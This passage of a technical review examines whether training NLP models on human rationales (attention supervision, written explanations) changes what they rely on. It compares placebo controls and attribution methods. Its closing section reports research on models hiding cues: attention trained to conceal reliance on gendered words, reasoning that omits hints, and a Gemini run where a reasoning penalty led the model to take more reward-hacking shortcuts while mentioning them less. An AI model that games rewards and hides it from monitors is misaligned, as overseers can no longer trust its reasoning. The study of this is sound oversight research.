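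The natural shortcuts remain in the data alongside the planted one. The e-SNLI test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so GPT-3 could have stopped following plural nouns and still reached 84.4% accuracy by relying on the word "sleeping" or on word overlap. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one strong cue at a time and suggest testing several weak ones together.

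A method that handles planted cues well on one task may not do so on another. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues of different strengths and compared three ways of fine-tuning language models, none of which used human rationales. The two methods that learn from preferences between answers could be relatively robust in mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning performed better on tasks with long, complex context.

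Researchers can also measure reliance on a natural cue, without planting a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava take the training examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one it predicts, such as pairs with "sleeping" that are not contradictions. They compare how often the model gives these examples the cue's label with how often it gives that label when the cue is absent. A significantly higher rate with the cue suggests that the model relies on it, which they then check by editing the cue out. Running this test on models trained with and without rationales would show whether rationales make a model less likely to answer "contradiction" just because the hypothesis contains "sleeping".

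## Controls with random and shuffled rationales

Human rationales could help a model because their content teaches it which words or reasons matter, or because the extra training target acts as noise that keeps it from memorising its training data. To find out which, researchers train another model on a control target that has the same form but the wrong content. On NLI, models trained on these controls mostly did worse than models trained without rationales. On sentiment classification, BERT gained nearly as much from random words as from the words people highlighted.

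If a model trained on human rationales outperforms one trained on random or shuffled rationales, the content of the human rationales matters. If random or shuffled rationales improve on ordinary training, the extra training target helps regardless of content. But these controls can also hurt performance by directing the model to the wrong words, so comparing human rationales with them can overstate how much human rationales help.

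### Shuffled attention targets on NLI

Stacey and colleagues moved the attention targets to random positions, separately within the premise and the hypothesis. In the swimming dog example, the targets for "dog" and "swims" might move to "brown" and the full stop. Some targets still land on cited words by chance, on average about one of the four in this example. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the two parts of MultiNLI averaged.

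| Attention target | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.40 |
| Human rationales | 90.17 | 80.15 | 73.28 |
| Shuffled rationales | 89.50 | 78.84 | 71.37 |

The shuffled targets lowered accuracy on every test, so whether supervising attention helps depends on the target. Shuffling kept each sentence's share of the target the same, so the model was still trained to give the premise just as much attention. Accuracy on SNLI-hard fell anyway, which counts against the idea that supervision helps only by directing more attention to the premise.

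Supervision with human rationales scored 0.67 points higher on SNLI than supervision with shuffled rationales, but 0.27 of those points come from the shuffled rationales making the model worse. Stacey and colleagues chose the strength of supervision, λ, and the three supervised attention heads for human rationales, and they report no separate search for shuffled ones. Such a search could have found a lower λ at which shuffled rationales did less harm or even helped slightly.

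### Shuffled explanations on NLI

Ross and colleagues tested the noise explanation on models that write a rationale after the label. They reasoned that even uninformative rationales might reduce overfitting, so they trained four models on 1,000 SNLI pairs with the rationales shuffled between pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with training on labels alone, with standard errors over five seeds.

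| Test set | BART-base | GPT-2 medium | BART-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | −4.71 ± 0.83 | −1.97 ± 0.75 | −0.59 ± 0.37 | −0.67 ± 0.41 |
| SNLI-hard | −5.60 ± 1.05 | −3.72 ± 1.46 | −1.81 ± 0.50 | −0.75 ± 0.70 |
| CAD | −5.60 ± 1.11 | −2.45 ± 0.95 | −2.11 ± 0.45 | −0.23 ± 0.18 |
| HANS | −0.21 ± 0.39 | +0.96 ± 0.55 | +0.86 ± 0.52 | +3.02 ± 0.98 |
| TEST-HARD | −4.40 ± 1.52 | 0.00 ± 3.09 | −2.51 ± 1.60 | −2.62 ± 1.25 |

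With shuffled explanations, all four models lost accuracy on most tests, but three of them gained on HANS. The labels in the training data were still correct, and half of the training examples had no explanation. The shuffled explanations must therefore have lowered accuracy by changing the weights that the model uses for both labels and explanations. This confirms that what a model learns to write after the label can change the label it predicts.

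Shuffled explanations are a harsh control because a randomly chosen explanation comes from a pair with a different label about two thirds of the time, so the model often had to write "contradiction" and then explain an entailment. The gap between real and shuffled explanations can therefore overstate how much real ones help. For BART-base on SNLI, the gap was 4.9 points, but real explanations raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 4.7.

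HANS is the only test whose results fit the noise explanation. Shuffled explanations raised T5-large's accuracy on it by 3 points, while real ones lowered it by 1.1. A model cannot learn that word overlap is unreliable from an explanation of a different pair, so the gain must have another cause. The model may have overfitted less to the overlap shortcut, but T5-large also lost accuracy on TEST-HARD, whose shortcuts include overlap. Its score on HANS was still about 55%, close to guessing. The result is mainly a reason not to credit the content of rationales for gains of a few points on HANS.

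### Random words on other tasks

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the largest placebo experiment on attention supervision, using sentiment, hate-speech and stance classification. For each text, they picked random words from outside the human rationale, as many as the rationale contained. If a short text had too few, they used all of them. They also tried a loss meant to spread attention evenly over the whole text.

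The table shows BERT's F1 after training on full-length film reviews. The scores for human and random words are averages over the five losses. The second figure in each cell is the average F1 on four sentiment datasets from other sources.

| Training reviews | No supervision | Even attention | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
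| 200 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.72 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.76 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words account for nearly all of the improvement, including on data from other sources. Human rationales outperform random words more clearly with 100 reviews. With the full training set, supervision makes almost no difference on average, whatever the target.

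Individual results vary much more than these averages. With squared-error loss and 500 reviews, human rationales scored 0.92 and random words 0.80, but with absolute-error loss, random words scored 0.92 and human rationales 0.81. Someone who tried only one loss could have concluded that either was better. Each score comes from three seeds and a test set of 189 reviews.

Results for the other tasks are harder to use. The stance test set has only 21 texts. For hate speech, the paper prints the same BERT scores as for short film-review snippets, so one of the two tables is wrong. DeBERTa's hate-speech scores are the best evidence that the content of rationales can matter on ordinary data. With 500 posts, its F1 averaged 0.39 without supervision, 0.51 with random words and 0.65 with human rationales, though the scores with random words varied widely between seeds. With all 14,102 posts, human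 rationales scored 0.73, about the same as the placebos of random words (0.72) and evenly spread attention (0.74), and no supervision scored 0.68. Human rationales also reduced BERT's reliance on planted punctuation more than random words did.

#### An earlier control with flipped rationales

Pieke (2023) had already tried a related placebo in *BERT, but Better*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University that Herrewijnen co-supervised. The thesis compared ordinary BERT with a model whose attention followed human rationales and one whose attention followed "flipped" rationales, meaning every word annotators had not highlighted. Unlike the two NLI studies, Pieke explicitly tuned λ, the number of supervised heads and the learning rate for the placebo as well.

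Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the thesis as evidence that performance can improve even when training steers attention away from informative words. But in their version of the film-review dataset, annotators highlighted only about 7% of the tokens. A flipped target is therefore close to even attention over the whole review, which makes it more a test of whether any attention target helps than of whether attention to the wrong words helps.

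### Does the extra loss prevent overfitting?

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to noise that hinders overfitting. They cite a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop, which showed that training with noise is equivalent to adding a standard penalty against overfitting.

To test this explanation, they trained models on data with shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising the examples. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Models with an attention loss did not fit the random labels, and the curves for human and random words looked similar.

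This shows that the attention loss slows memorisation whichever words it targets, but not that slower memorisation caused the gains on correctly labelled data. With 100 reviews, a batch size of 16 and five passes through the data, BERT received only about 35 updates, so it may have learned too little about sentiment rather than memorised too much.

The search for training settings may also explain some of the gains. For unsupervised BERT trained on 100 film-review snippets, the search chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200 to 600 times lower than the rates for the models with human or random targets. A model barely changes during training at that rate, so anything that led the search to a normal learning rate would have looked like an improvement, even without good rationales or useful noise.

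A target that spreads attention evenly over the words also has no human content, but it mostly gave no benefit on sentiment. This may be because an even target is the same for every text and so adds little noise, whereas random words change unpredictably from text to text. The hate-speech result with all the posts doesn't fit this explanation, since even attention did as well there as any other target.

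### Why placebos hurt on NLI but helped elsewhere

The experiments differ in how much training data they used. Stacey and colleagues trained on all of SNLI, where overfitting should be less of a problem and noise should therefore help less, while Herrewijnen and colleagues found their largest gains with a few hundred examples. But data size can't be the whole explanation, because Ross and colleagues used only 1,000 pairs and their placebo still did harm. Ross and colleagues also trained models to write text instead of following an attention target, and stopped training when validation accuracy no longer improved, which already limits overfitting.

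The task probably matters too. A film review usually has many words that reveal its sentiment, so a random selection can still give a model enough evidence. A sentence pair in SNLI may have only two or three words that decide the label. If the attention target moves from "swims" to "brown", the model loses direct access to half of the contradiction.

The targets also differed in how sharply they separated marked from unmarked words. Stacey and colleagues put all the target weight on the marked words, so shuffling the marks can change almost all of the target. Herrewijnen and colleagues used a softmax, which leaves weight on every word. In an average film review of 489 tokens, 33 of them in the rationale, each rationale token has a target of 0.0050 and each other token 0.0018. Moving the marks to 33 other tokens leaves 90% of the target unchanged. BERT may have benefited equally from human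 and random words partly because the two targets were nearly the same.

This overlap is only part of the explanation. In the short snippets, where rationales cover nearly half the tokens, the two targets share about 56% of their weight, but random words still did as well as human rationales with 200 snippets (both averaged 0.78). Two of the five losses use the marks without a softmax, and human rationales had no consistent lead with those either. With these two losses, human rationales averaged 0.56 and random words 0.60 with 100 reviews, compared with 0.90 and 0.87 with 500.

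How the researchers chose the random words cannot explain the conflict. Herrewijnen and colleagues excluded rationale words wherever they could, while shuffling within a sentence sometimes leaves an attention target on a rationale word. The NLI control should therefore have done less harm than theirs, but it did more.

The studies also applied the loss differently. Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads separately, while Herrewijnen and colleagues supervised the average of all the heads, so some heads could follow random words and others could still track useful ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that averaging only the top three heads made no significant difference, but this still constrains each head less than supervising it separately.

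They also searched a much wider range of λ, from 0.1 to 100, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 in the NLI study. Before the search, they scaled the attention loss to match the initial classification loss. They list one λ for each loss and amount of training data, with no separate values for random words, so neither study reports tuning λ separately for its control.

### How much information human rationales contain

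Random words may also do well because human rationales are less informative than they seem. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that annotators may disagree about which words to highlight and may leave out words that would also justify the label. A randomly chosen word outside the rationale can therefore be useful evidence.

An attention loss trains the model to attend less to any word the explanation omits. In the LIREx example of a man standing on a motorbike and the hypothesis "A man sitting in a car", an explanation about standing and sitting would reduce attention to "motorbike" and "car", which are equally good evidence. Because e-SNLI has only one explanation per training pair, the model never receives the other reason.

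*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such disagreement in hate-speech data using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For English posts with three annotators each, alpha was 0.49 for the highlighted words and 0.42 for the labels. For Portuguese comments annotated by two experts, it was 0.62 for the words and 0.75 for the labels. The paper also cites NLI research in which annotators agreed on a label but gave different reasons for it.

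Combining the annotators' highlights could recover some of the lost information. Muscato and colleagues compared majority-vote highlights with graded targets, which give a word more weight when more annotators chose it. In models with supervised attention, switching to graded targets changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points. They also changed the labels in the same way and used a single seed, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

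They also trained on randomly sampled words. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.9% in English and stayed at 90.4% in Portuguese. But the English model trained on random words matched human highlights about as closely as the one trained on majority highlights. That would be surprising if the random words came from anywhere in the post, so the English model may not be a true control.

### What an NLI study would need to test

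The shuffled targets of Stacey and colleagues differ from human rationales in more than one way. Nouns make up 46% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI, and shuffling moves much of the target onto articles, prepositions and punctuation. Human rationales could have performed better only because they direct attention to words that carry meaning, which a program could identify without annotators. Joshi and colleagues found that a general word list worked about as well for sentiment as highlights for each text, which makes this explanation plausible.

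A stronger control would replace each highlighted word with an unhighlighted word of the same part of speech from the same sentence. Another would highlight all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in both sentences. If human rationales beat both controls, then which words the annotators chose matters. If human rationales only match the controls, e-SNLI's highlights add little beyond part-of-speech information.

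Each attention target would need its own search over λ, which heads to supervise, and the learning rate, with the same number of trials. The baseline without attention supervision would need an equal search over ordinary ways to limit overfitting, such as stopping earlier or randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout). Otherwise, a gain from any attention target could just reflect a badly tuned baseline.

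The experiment should also cover training sets from about 1,000 pairs to all of SNLI, because no placebo study of attention supervision on NLI has varied the amount of data. It would need several random draws of each placebo. It would also need about 25 seeds, as in the original experiment, because the gain on SNLI was only 0.4 points. Pairs with edited premises would be the most useful test.

For written rationales, a fairer control would shuffle explanations only among pairs with the same label. The model would still learn how people explain a contradiction, but not why a given pair is one. Running this control on 50,000 or 100,000 pairs as well as 1,000 would show whether the losses that Ross and colleagues found with more data come from the explanations' content or from training the model to write explanations at all.

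## Whether the trained models rely on the words in the rationales

Supervising BERT's attention in NLI clearly changes which words receive attention, but it is much less clear that the classifier then bases its labels on those words. In sentiment classification, attention in the last layer shifted to the human rationales, while the best measures of what the whole network used barely changed. Written rationales raise a similar problem, since a model can write a sensible reason for a label it chose by a shortcut.

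### How attention changes in NLI

In the last layer of ordinary BERT, only 22.86% of the [CLS] token's attention goes to the premise and the separator after it. Stacey and colleagues found that supervising all 12 heads raised this share to 50.89%. Attention also shifted between parts of speech. The table gives the percentage of [CLS] attention that went to each one, averaged over five seeds.

| Part of speech | Ordinary BERT | 3 supervised heads | 12 supervised heads |
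|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 28.1 | 43.5 | 54.3 |
| Verbs | 14.3 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Adjectives | 5.2 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Determiners, such as "a" | 14.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Prepositions | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Auxiliaries, such as "is" | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Punctuation | 14.2 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.1 |

In ordinary BERT, a full stop received more attention than any other token in 18.0% of sentence pairs. After supervision, the top token was most often "man" (2.7% of pairs), followed by "outside" (2.5%).

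The supervised heads can also predict which words annotators highlighted in new pairs. Stacey and colleagues counted every word above a certain attention weight as a predicted highlight and scored the predictions with F1 (0 to 100). For words in the hypothesis, supervision raised the score from 49.8 to 69.1. An earlier network trained specifically to predict highlights alongside the label scored 65.4. For words in the premise, supervision raised the score from almost zero to 56.9.

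These results show that the attention loss worked as intended, though some change was expected because the loss trains attention directly. Accuracy did not closely follow attention. Supervising 12 heads moved more attention onto nouns and verbs than supervising three did, but improved accuracy less.

A model can attend to the right words and still fail to work out how they relate. In one of the researchers' examples, the explanation for the pair was "One must be happy in order to have a big grin". The supervised model correctly attended to "grin" in the premise and "happy" in the hypothesis, but it still labelled the pair neutral, the same mistake that ordinary BERT made. In another pair, the supervised model attended to "person" and "child" and correctly answered neutral, where ordinary BERT answered contradiction. Attending to the right words may have helped there.

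### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on several tasks, including NLI. They compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed a word, and often found only a weak correlation. They also kept the rest of a trained network fixed and could often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be called the reason for it.

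Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, instead of training a model to produce them. This allows far more freedom than a network has when it must compute the weights for every example with one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another does not refute the first.

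They then ran a stricter test by training whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. To find out whether the original weights contained useful information, they gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more. But on some datasets, a network with fixed, equal weights was about as accurate as one that learned them, so attention could explain little in those cases. They concluded that attention can be informative, and that researchers should check this for each model and task.

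This defence is weaker for supervised attention. It applies to attention weights that a network learned because they helped it predict labels. A network with supervised attention is also trained to match its weights to the words annotators highlighted, so the weights can match the highlights without having much effect on the predicted label.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models with a penalty for attention to certain words, such as gendered words when the task was to predict someone's occupation from a biography. The models learned to give these words almost no attention but still used them, and lost little accuracy. People who were shown the attention weights were less likely to notice that a model relied on gender.

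An attention loss based on human rationales works in nearly the same way, because it also lowers attention on a chosen set of words, in this case all those that annotators did not cite. The people who use it don't intend to deceive, but gradient descent minimizes the loss whatever their intention. The result is therefore a good reason not to judge a supervised model by the attention weights it was trained to produce.

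### An independent measure of reliance

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether supervision changed anything besides the supervised attention, using sentiment analysis rather than NLI. They trained BigBird on 6,920 film-review snippets with 15 random seeds, and supervised the average of the attention heads in the last layer. They then scored each word's importance with several attribution methods not used in training.

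DecompX, the most thorough of these, splits each token's vector into the parts that come from each input word and tracks those parts through every layer up to the classifier. ALTI also combines all the layers, but leaves out the feed-forward networks that process each token between attention steps. Before relying on these methods, Ferreira and colleagues checked how the model's prediction changed when they kept only the words each method ranked highest, or removed those words. DecompX and ALTI identified influential words better than the other methods.

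Supervision raised the agreement between attention and human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, where 50 is chance, but the agreement between DecompX and the rationales barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The unsupervised model was therefore already using the rationale words somewhat more than other words, and supervision did not make it use them more.

The ALTI results are less clear, because ALTI's agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues treat this as a small effect. Part of the increase may be mechanical, because ALTI's calculation uses the supervised attention weights as one of its inputs.

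Two further checks support the result from DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues ranked the words in each text by importance, and only the rankings based on attention differed much between supervised and unsupervised models. They also measured the agreement of attention in each layer separately, and supervision had changed it only in the last layer.

#### How a model can satisfy the loss without using the words

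A deep network can do this because the last layer does not receive plain words. Suppose a film review contains a planted exclamation mark that reveals its label. A lower layer could detect the mark and add the same signal *s* to the vector of every token. If $u_i$ is everything else that token *i* contributes in the last layer, then [CLS] receives

$$\sum_i a_i\,(u_i + s) = \sum_i a_i u_i + s$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. The signal arrives in full whatever the weights are. The model could put all its attention on "rewarding" and "funny", bring the attention loss close to zero, and still take its answer from the exclamation mark. The content that [CLS] carries over from the layers below is a second such route.

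Real networks do not copy signals this neatly, but they do mix information between tokens in every layer, and the argument shows that the loss does not prevent this. DecompX tracks this mixing, so its results can differ from those of attention.

#### Forcing the model to use the words

Attention rollout is harder to satisfy in this way. It averages each layer's attention weights with a term for the information that a token keeps from the layer below, then multiplies the results across layers. If other tokens received information from the exclamation mark in a lower layer, rollout attributes some of their importance to the exclamation mark. Ferreira and colleagues supervised rollout and also input times gradient, another score that depends on the whole network.

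In ordinary joint training, neither had much effect. Rollout's agreement with the rationales rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. Training barely reduced the explanation loss, apparently because reducing it would have increased the label loss.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore limited the explanation loss. They first trained models on that loss alone to see how low it could go, then trained classifiers to predict the label as well as possible while keeping the loss near its minimum. The table gives the agreement of attention and DecompX on snippets, F1 on test data from the training source, and average F1 on test data from four other sources.

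| Supervised measure | Agreement of attention | Agreement of DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input times gradient, joint | 44.6 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, limited | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, limited | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
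| Input times gradient, limited | 63.9 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Even with the limit, supervising the last layer's attention did not raise DecompX's agreement with the rationales. Limiting rollout raised it from 58.5 to 76.9, so this model did rely more on the rationale words. It was also about 3 points less accurate on the training source and about 2 points less accurate on the others.

These results undermine the usual account of why supervision helps. The model with ordinary attention supervision was the most accurate on other sources, but it relied on the rationale words no more than the unsupervised model did. The models that relied on them most were the least accurate. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one benefit of ordinary supervision is fewer bad training runs. On full-length film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

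However, the loss of accuracy under the limit is not clear evidence that the models became less robust. The model with limited rollout lost more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data, so it became worse at classifying sentiment in general rather than specifically less robust. The model with limited input times gradient lost more on other sources, but its scores on full-length reviews had a standard deviation of 15 points, which suggests that some of its runs failed.

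The limit is also extreme, because it pushes the model to spread importance evenly over the rationale words and give almost none to the rest of the text. Ferreira and colleagues varied the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100 and found that the label loss rose gradually as the explanation loss fell. A moderate increase in reliance might therefore raise the label loss only slightly.

The quality of the rationales matters too. An algorithm derived the rationales for these snippets from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, not from words people had highlighted as rationales. If the algorithm left out useful words, a model that has to avoid those words will be less accurate, but that would be little evidence about human explanations in general.

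Even forced reliance on the rationale words carried over only partly to new data. With limited rollout, rollout's agreement rose by 61 points on the snippets, from 27.9 to 89.1, but by only 13 on full-length film reviews, from 49.6 to 62.8. A model can therefore learn to use the rationale words in short snippets without learning to find them in a long review.

#### Whether the result applies to NLI

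Ferreira and colleagues doubt that the results would differ on other tasks, because their questions concern the method itself. The equation above supports this view, since it would also hold for BERT on a sentence pair. But they tested only one task and one pretrained model, and two findings on NLI suggest that supervision had a greater effect there.

The more convincing evidence is that shuffled attention targets lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. If BERT could match any attention target in its last layer without changing how it computes labels, shuffling the targets would not have lowered accuracy. The attention loss must therefore have changed something that the classifier uses.

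Supervising the last layer also roughly doubled the premise's share of attention in the layer below, whereas Ferreira and colleagues found changes only in the last layer. The measures differ, since a layer can attend more to the premise without attending more to the cited words within it. Attention in the lower layer has the same weakness as evidence as attention in the last layer, but the change there makes it less plausible that BERT merely rearranged its final attention weights.

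Neither finding shows which words the supervised NLI model uses. Applying DecompX to the model would test this directly, and would also show whether the premise words that gain attention also gain influence on the label.

### SHAP and the limits of attribution methods

Herrewijnen and colleagues found a similar result with a different method, SHAP, again outside NLI. SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It estimates a word's contribution from how much the output changes when the word is present rather than masked, averaged over many combinations of the other words. They applied it to 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance, which has a smaller test set).

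The table shows BERT's agreement with human rationales after training on 6,541 film-review snippets. Agreement is measured as the chance that a word in the rationale ranks above a word outside it. Each range covers the results from five losses.

| Attention target | Agreement of attention | Agreement of SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Random words | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Human rationales | 0.74–0.83 | 0.60–0.62 |

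Human rationales had a large effect on attention and, if anything, slightly lowered SHAP's agreement with the rationales. (The paper prints these figures for two tasks, film reviews and hate speech, and F1 scores of about 0.9 fit film reviews much better.) Across all their experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues found no correlation between attention's agreement with the rationales and SHAP's.

SHAP's agreement tended to be higher in more accurate models. On 500 full-length reviews, for example, it was 0.53 for unsupervised BERT, which had an F1 of 0.74, and 0.61 with squared-error supervision, which raised F1 to 0.92. Such an increase could just mean that the model had learned the task, since judging sentiment requires using words that express it.

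#### When behaviour changes but SHAP does not

In the planted-punctuation experiment, giving human rationales more weight in training made models follow the punctuation less, but SHAP agreement did not reflect this. The researchers write that either the change in the models was subtle or SHAP could not detect it.

The way they used SHAP may be part of the reason. An average review has 33 rationale tokens and 456 others. Suppose 20 of the 456 are planted punctuation marks. If a model ranked all 20 above every rationale word before supervision and below every rationale word afterwards, agreement would rise by only 20/456, or about 0.04. Reporting the SHAP values of the punctuation marks would be a much more sensitive test of how the model treats this shortcut.

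This also matters for the findings on DecompX, because agreement with human rationales measures whether a model relies more on the cited words than on other words. A model could replace one harmful shortcut with many harmless words outside the rationale without changing its agreement. The results of Ferreira and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against the claim that supervision makes models rely on the cited words, but weaker evidence against the claim that it reduces reliance on a particular shortcut.

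#### Tests that remove words

Another approach is to remove the words that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the model's confidence should fall sharply. Researchers call the size of this fall comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall when the model receives only those words, and it should be small.

Eilertsen and colleagues tested BERT on hate speech, using explanations taken from its attention. Supervision raised the overlap between these explanations and human rationales from 0.130 to 0.539 on an F1 measure. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, so the supervised model was slightly more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the full text. But comprehensiveness worsened slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417.

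The explanations had therefore become much more like people's, but removing the highlighted words affected the predictions no more than before. Perhaps the model can recognise hate speech from the highlighted words alone, but can also do so from the rest of the post. This would be reasonable for a classifier, but it also means that supervision had not made the model depend on the words its attention highlighted.

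Tests like these have problems of their own. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, lists several that earlier researchers identified:

- A text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is odd.
- A network often has several routes to the same answer, and can compensate when a word it normally uses is gone.
- There is usually no independent record of what the model used, so researchers end up judging one imperfect method by another.

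SHAP shares the first of these problems because it also relies on incomplete texts. DecompX works on the full text but has to make assumptions about how to divide a network's output among the inputs.

Agreement with human rationales cannot show what a model relies on, because agreement can rise while the model stays the same. Mihaila's method trains a small network to predict human rationales from BERT's attention weights and leaves BERT unchanged, including its predictions and whatever it bases them on. On hate speech, these explanations reached an F1 of 0.473 against human rationales, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen existing methods. Mihaila concludes that agreement with human rationales is a more principled standard for explanations in high-stakes uses, which may be right if the aim is an explanation that people can understand.

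### Whether a written rationale and its label depend on each other

When a model writes a rationale, the reason it gives may be unrelated to its label. A label-first model writes the rationale too late to influence the label, so at best both depend on the same features of the sentence pair.

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether T5 derives its labels and rationales from the same information. One adds gradually increasing random noise to the vectors of the input words. If T5 does use the same information for both, the labels and rationales should get worse at similar levels of noise. If one stayed good while the other became random, they would have to depend on different information.

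Their other test uses gradients to find the input words that most affect the label, then checks whether those words are also important for the rationale. In the swimming dog example, a model would do badly on this test if it relied on "swims" to write its explanation but not to choose its label.

T5 did fairly well on both tests, for NLI and for commonsense questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues present passing the tests as a necessary condition for a faithful rationale, not proof of one. The noise test is especially lenient, because enough noise in every word vector will damage anything the model does.

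Neither test was designed to find shortcuts, and a model that uses a shortcut could pass both. Suppose T5 predicts contradiction for the dog pair because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", then writes "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The conflict with swimming had no influence on the label, but comparing important words would largely miss this because "sleeping" is important for both the label and the rationale. A better test for this case would edit the premise so that the dog is lying down. If the rationale changes and the label stays the same, the label did not depend on the reason given.

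On new data, a model can also give the right label with a poor rationale. The early network of Camburu and colleagues labelled MultiNLI pairs far better than it explained them.

When the rationale comes before the prediction, researchers can change the rationale to test whether the model depends on it, as Kumar and Talukdar did with NILE. The extra training that made NILE depend on its explanations also lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI, much as forcing models to rely on rationale words lowered their accuracy on sentiment. The causes probably differ, because the explanations NILE generated were often wrong.

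A more basic limit of rationales in the style of e-SNLI is that annotators wrote them to explain why a label is correct. No annotator wrote that a pair is a contradiction because hypotheses about sleeping usually contradict their premises, or that it is neutral because the hypothesis is long. A model trained to imitate these explanations therefore gets no examples that mention a shortcut, so the absence of shortcuts from its rationales is no evidence that it does not use them.

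### Whether written reasoning reports the cues a model used

Newer models that reason before answering do sometimes reveal their shortcuts. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that when a frontier model plans to subvert a task, it commonly states the plan in its reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning includes everything that matters.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

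This design avoids most of the difficulties with attribution methods because the researchers know which cue they added and can see that it changed the answer. The same approach would work for NLI. One could compare a model's answers to a premise with and without a planted cue, then check whether its rationale mentions the cue whenever the cue changed the label.

#### What happened when Google penalised shortcuts in written reasoning

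Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative about its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Here, a shortcut is any way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, which is broader than relying on a misleading feature in a dataset. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

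Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving, even though it was taking more shortcuts than before.

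In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison makes the penalty the likely cause. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

#### How far the parallel goes

The run resembles attention supervision in that both directly train something people can inspect, such as attention weights or written reasoning, and only indirectly affect how the model reaches its answer. The attention or reasoning can then improve while the process that produces the answer stays the same or gets worse. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with forbidden words, which received little attention after training but still influenced the model's answers.

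But penalising a model's reasoning is different from teaching it to imitate human rationales. Google's penalty trained the model to stop mentioning shortcuts that it had previously mentioned, whereas a T5 model trained on e-SNLI doesn't start out mentioning them. The T5 model also learns from correct labels and human explanations, while Google's model learned by trial and error from a score that it could raise without doing the task as intended. Imitation might discourage shortcuts, if learning to explain the conflict between two sentences helps the model detect it. The Google run therefore doesn't show how often a model trained on human rationales would omit the shortcuts it used.

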